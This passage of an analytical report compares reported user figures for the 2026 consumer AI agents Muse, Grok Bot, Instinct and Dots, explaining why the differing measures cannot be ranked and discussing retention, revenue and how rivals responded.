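Three weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave analysts a much larger number. He said more than 10 million people had set up Muse agents and a quarter of them used Muse daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (Ammon News, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates of 10.9 million downloads in the first 40 days and 2.5 million daily users on 16 October. Both estimates are close to Meta's figures,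 since a quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million, which makes both sets of numbers more believable.

Instinct, a personal agent from a startup of the same name, is far smaller. It has no app, so people text, phone or email it, and they need an invitation to join. 董 reported that it had more than 100,000 users in September, and Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026) repeats the number. Neither defines a user. 龙, in *用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元*, reports that Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, put growth at about 10% a day. At that rate, 100,000 users would become a million in about 24 days. But each user gets only five invitations and the company has run short of compute, so the count partly reflects limits on how many people could join.

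OpenAI announced its agent, Dots, on 29 September in *Introducing dots*. At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT's expensive Pro plan could use it. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that Dots needed a lot of compute and that a small launch would help the company learn how people used it. On 2 December, OpenAI added Dots to the $20 Plus plan at no extra cost. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also lists two business plans that include Dots, and large companies on ChatGPT Enterprise now get it by default.

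OpenAI does not seem to have published a user count for Dots. If it publishes one now, existing subscribers will make the number as hard to interpret as Grok Bot's.

The largest number that people might associate with Grok Bot comes from SpaceX's share-sale filing, which reported about 117 million monthly users of "Grok's AI features" as of 31 March. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) gives 89 million for the end of 2025. Social Media Today treated the 117 million as users of the older Grok chatbot and calculated that they were 21% of X's users. But SpaceX counted 550 million monthly users across Grok and X together, and the 117 million are those who used any Grok feature, presumably including people who asked it about a post on X and never opened the Grok app. The figure also predates Grok Bot by more than four months, so it shows how many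 people SpaceX could advertise the agent to, not how many use it.

| Product | Count | Date (2026) | What it counts | Reported by | Price to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | 418,000 | 14 September | Weekly users | SpaceX, via 董 | Paid plan or trial |
| Grok Bot | 800,000 | Early October | Paid weekly users | SpaceX, via Osmonbekov | Paid plan |
| Muse | Over 3 million | By 1 October | People who gave it a prompt that week | The Information, from Meta's data | Free |
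| Muse | Over 4 million | About 1 October | People who used it in any way that week | The Information, from Meta's data | Free |
| Muse | 2.5 million | 16 October | Daily users | Sensor Tower, via Ammon News | Free |
| Muse | 10.9 million | First 40 days | Downloads | Sensor Tower, via Ammon News | Free |
| Muse | Over 10 million | 21 October | Accounts set up | Meta, via Osmonbekov | Free |
| Instinct | Over 100,000 | September | "Users", undefined | 董 | Free, by invitation |
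| Grok features | 117 million | 31 March | Monthly users, including within X | SpaceX | Mostly free |

### Why the numbers can't be ranked

An agent's reported size depends heavily on the measure used. In the same week of October, Muse's size was 10.9 million by one measure and 2.5 million by another.

Muse's 10 million accounts include those of people who tried it once and stopped. SpaceX has never published the equivalent number for Grok Bot, which would count everyone who has ever created a Bot.

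In September, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Muse had four times as many downloads as Grok Bot's app, 董 reported. If that ratio covers all downloads from each launch to 22 September, a period of two weeks for Muse and six for Grok Bot, Muse averaged about twelve times as many downloads per week. But downloads exclude people who reach Muse through Messenger or use Grok Bot only on a computer.

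Weekly counts are closer to one another, but they also depend on how "use" is defined. At least a quarter of the people who used Muse "in some way" in a week may have only read a suggestion or checked on an earlier job, without giving it a prompt. SpaceX hasn't disclosed which definition it uses. If it used the broader one and Grok Bot's users behaved like Muse's, only about 314,000 of September's 418,000 users would have asked a Bot to do anything that week.

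Paid weekly users are an even narrower group, and a free product may have hardly any. Ranking agents by that measure would put Grok Bot far above Instinct, whose users have no way to pay.

### Muse and Grok Bot side by side

Early October is the best time to compare Muse and Grok Bot, since both have a weekly count from about then. Muse had between 3 and 4 million weekly users, roughly four or five times Grok Bot's 800,000. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because SpaceX's figure excludes people on a free trial. Daily estimates from later in the month also show Muse with about four times as many users. Comparing Muse's 10 million accounts with Grok Bot's 800,000 weekly users would greatly overstate the gap, at 12.5 times.

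Muse was also newer, having been out for a little over three weeks, while Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users at 34 days. On that comparison, Muse was seven to ten times as large, even though it had customers in only two countries.

Willingness to pay is harder to compare. Muse's users pay only if they want more agent work or a more advanced model, and Meta does not seem to have published how many do. As a rough guide, SuperGrok's 1.9 million subscribers were 1.6% of the people who used Grok's features. If the same share of Muse's 10 million account holders paid, Meta would have 160,000 paying users, two-fifths of Grok Bot's 400,000.

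But many Grok Bot users were already paying for Cursor or the Grok chatbot. If only a fifth of Grok Bot users subscribed because of the agent, SpaceX would also have 160,000 people who had shown they would pay for an agent. The October count is good evidence that a typical Grok Bot user brings in more subscription money than a typical Muse user, but much weaker evidence that more people would pay for SpaceX's agent than for Meta's.

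Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Zuckerberg put the average purchase at more than $200 but didn't name a fee. Shinn, describing his own plans for Instinct, said Shopify takes 2% to 3% of a sale and Amazon about 10%. At 3%, Meta would earn $6 on a $200 purchase and would need 4 million purchases a month to match what 800,000 subscribers would pay SpaceX at $30 each. At 10%, it would need 1.2 million. With 10 million accounts, Meta could reach either number, so SpaceX's lead in paying users may not become a lead in revenue.

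### How rivals responded

Meta probably did not build Muse in response to Grok Bot. The two launches were only 28 days apart, and SpaceX took seven weeks to build Grok Bot.

The Information reported on 21 September, according to 董's summary, that OpenAI was developing features to compete more directly with Grok Bot and discussing what to do about Muse. It planned to repackage and rename technology it already had in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Staff called the product "Codex Bot" and were building it on OpenClaw, the free agent whose creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI in February. Outsiders had found a second name, "Aeon", in the code of ChatGPT's Android app, along with a data field that seemed to allow several agents in one chat, as Grok Bot does.

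OpenAI launched Dots eight days after that report. Its purpose is closer to Grok Bot's, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, presented it as an answer to Meta. Casey Newton, of the newsletter Platformer, had a Dot draft an email to a lawyer, answer a bookkeeper's questions and help complete an insurance form. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Newton found it highly capable and focused on real work. Altman told reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product eventually.

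Much of OpenAI's disadvantage was in how it presented its agent. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI had offered since 9 July, could already carry out scheduled tasks across several apps while the user was away, but many ChatGPT users didn't know it existed. SpaceX's named Bots made the same kind of ability much easier to notice.

OpenAI's reaction shows that it took Grok Bot seriously as a product. The reaction isn't evidence for SpaceX's user figures, because OpenAI was already working on its response when the figure of 418,000 reached the press on 22 September.

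Anthropic also seems to have influenced SpaceX. It introduced Claude Tag on 23 June, seven weeks before Grok Bot. Claude Tag puts Claude in a company's Slack channels as a team member that people can give tasks to. SpaceX added something similar with its shared Bots in late September.

### An audience of billions or a place in daily work

Some commentators expect the companies with the largest audiences to win. Meta's apps have 3.6 billion daily users, and Meta can show Muse to all of them in the countries where Muse operates. It is also advertising Muse heavily. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October, up from 23% in September. 凤凰网's *Muse持续“霸榜”，上线头40天美国下载量超1000万* (2026) compares Muse's 10.2 million US downloads in its first 40 days with 3.7 million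 for ChatGPT's app, 500,000 for Grok's and 200,000 for Claude's over the same period after their launches.

A large company may copy a small one's product before users have made a habit of it. In *没有App、14个人、免费用*, 林 and 郑 compare Instinct with Clubhouse, an invitation-only audio app that investors valued at $4 billion in 2021. Twitter, Facebook and Spotify released their own versions within months, and two years later Clubhouse laid off more than half its staff. 林 and 郑 accept that people who have given Instinct their credit card and inbox will be reluctant to leave. But that reluctance doesn't give anyone else a reason to join, as having all their friends on a social network does.

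The opposing argument is that an agent is much harder to replace than a chatbot once it has become part of someone's work. 董 gives the example of a Bot that manages an inbox and knows its owner's writing style and most important clients. A rival with a billion users would still have to learn all of that. Meta's billions of users also didn't give it the advantage people expected when it released a competitor to ChatGPT in 2024.

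Claude is a better example. It had the weakest launch of the four apps by downloads, but by March 2026 it was far ahead of Grok among the companies that Enterprise Technology Research surveyed. Anthropic gained that lead by selling to programmers and businesses.

Shinn offers the most direct evidence on habits. He says 40% of Instinct's users share a credit card within three weeks, and 80% of those who share something sensitive keep using the agent. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show that sharing a card makes people stay, because people who already like an agent are more likely to trust it with their card. Instinct's users are also unusual. Their purchases total more than $1 billion a year, or about $10,000 each if there are 100,000 of them, and half of that is for travel.

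Muse's retention partly supports both sides. Sensor Tower estimates that 30% of its new US users were still using the app after seven days and 23% after fourteen, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for rivals such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Muse kept a larger share of its new users even though heavy advertising usually attracts people who are only curious. But it lost 23% of its remaining users in the second week, while the rivals lost 16%. At those rates, the rivals' retention would overtake Muse's in about the sixth week. Losses usually slow down, so the rates probably won't hold, but two weeks is too short to show whether Meta's audience will stay.

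An agent that is part of someone's work may also be easier to replace than 董 suggests. Most of what a Bot works on stays in Gmail, Slack or the accounting system, where another agent can reach it. The blogger VelvetShark moved months of established work from OpenClaw to Grok Bot and had results within five days. A company whose whole team depends on a shared Bot would find it harder to move, because it would have to rebuild the Bot's routines and memory and persuade everyone to change at once. Such companies are probably the customers Grok Bot is most likely to keep when a rival is free.

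Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents eventually to stop "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human". Using websites like a human is one of Grok Bot's main selling points. Li also expects businesses to adopt the standard unevenly. Old supplier portals will probably be among the last to change, so Grok Bot's approach should remain useful for longer in offices than in online shopping.
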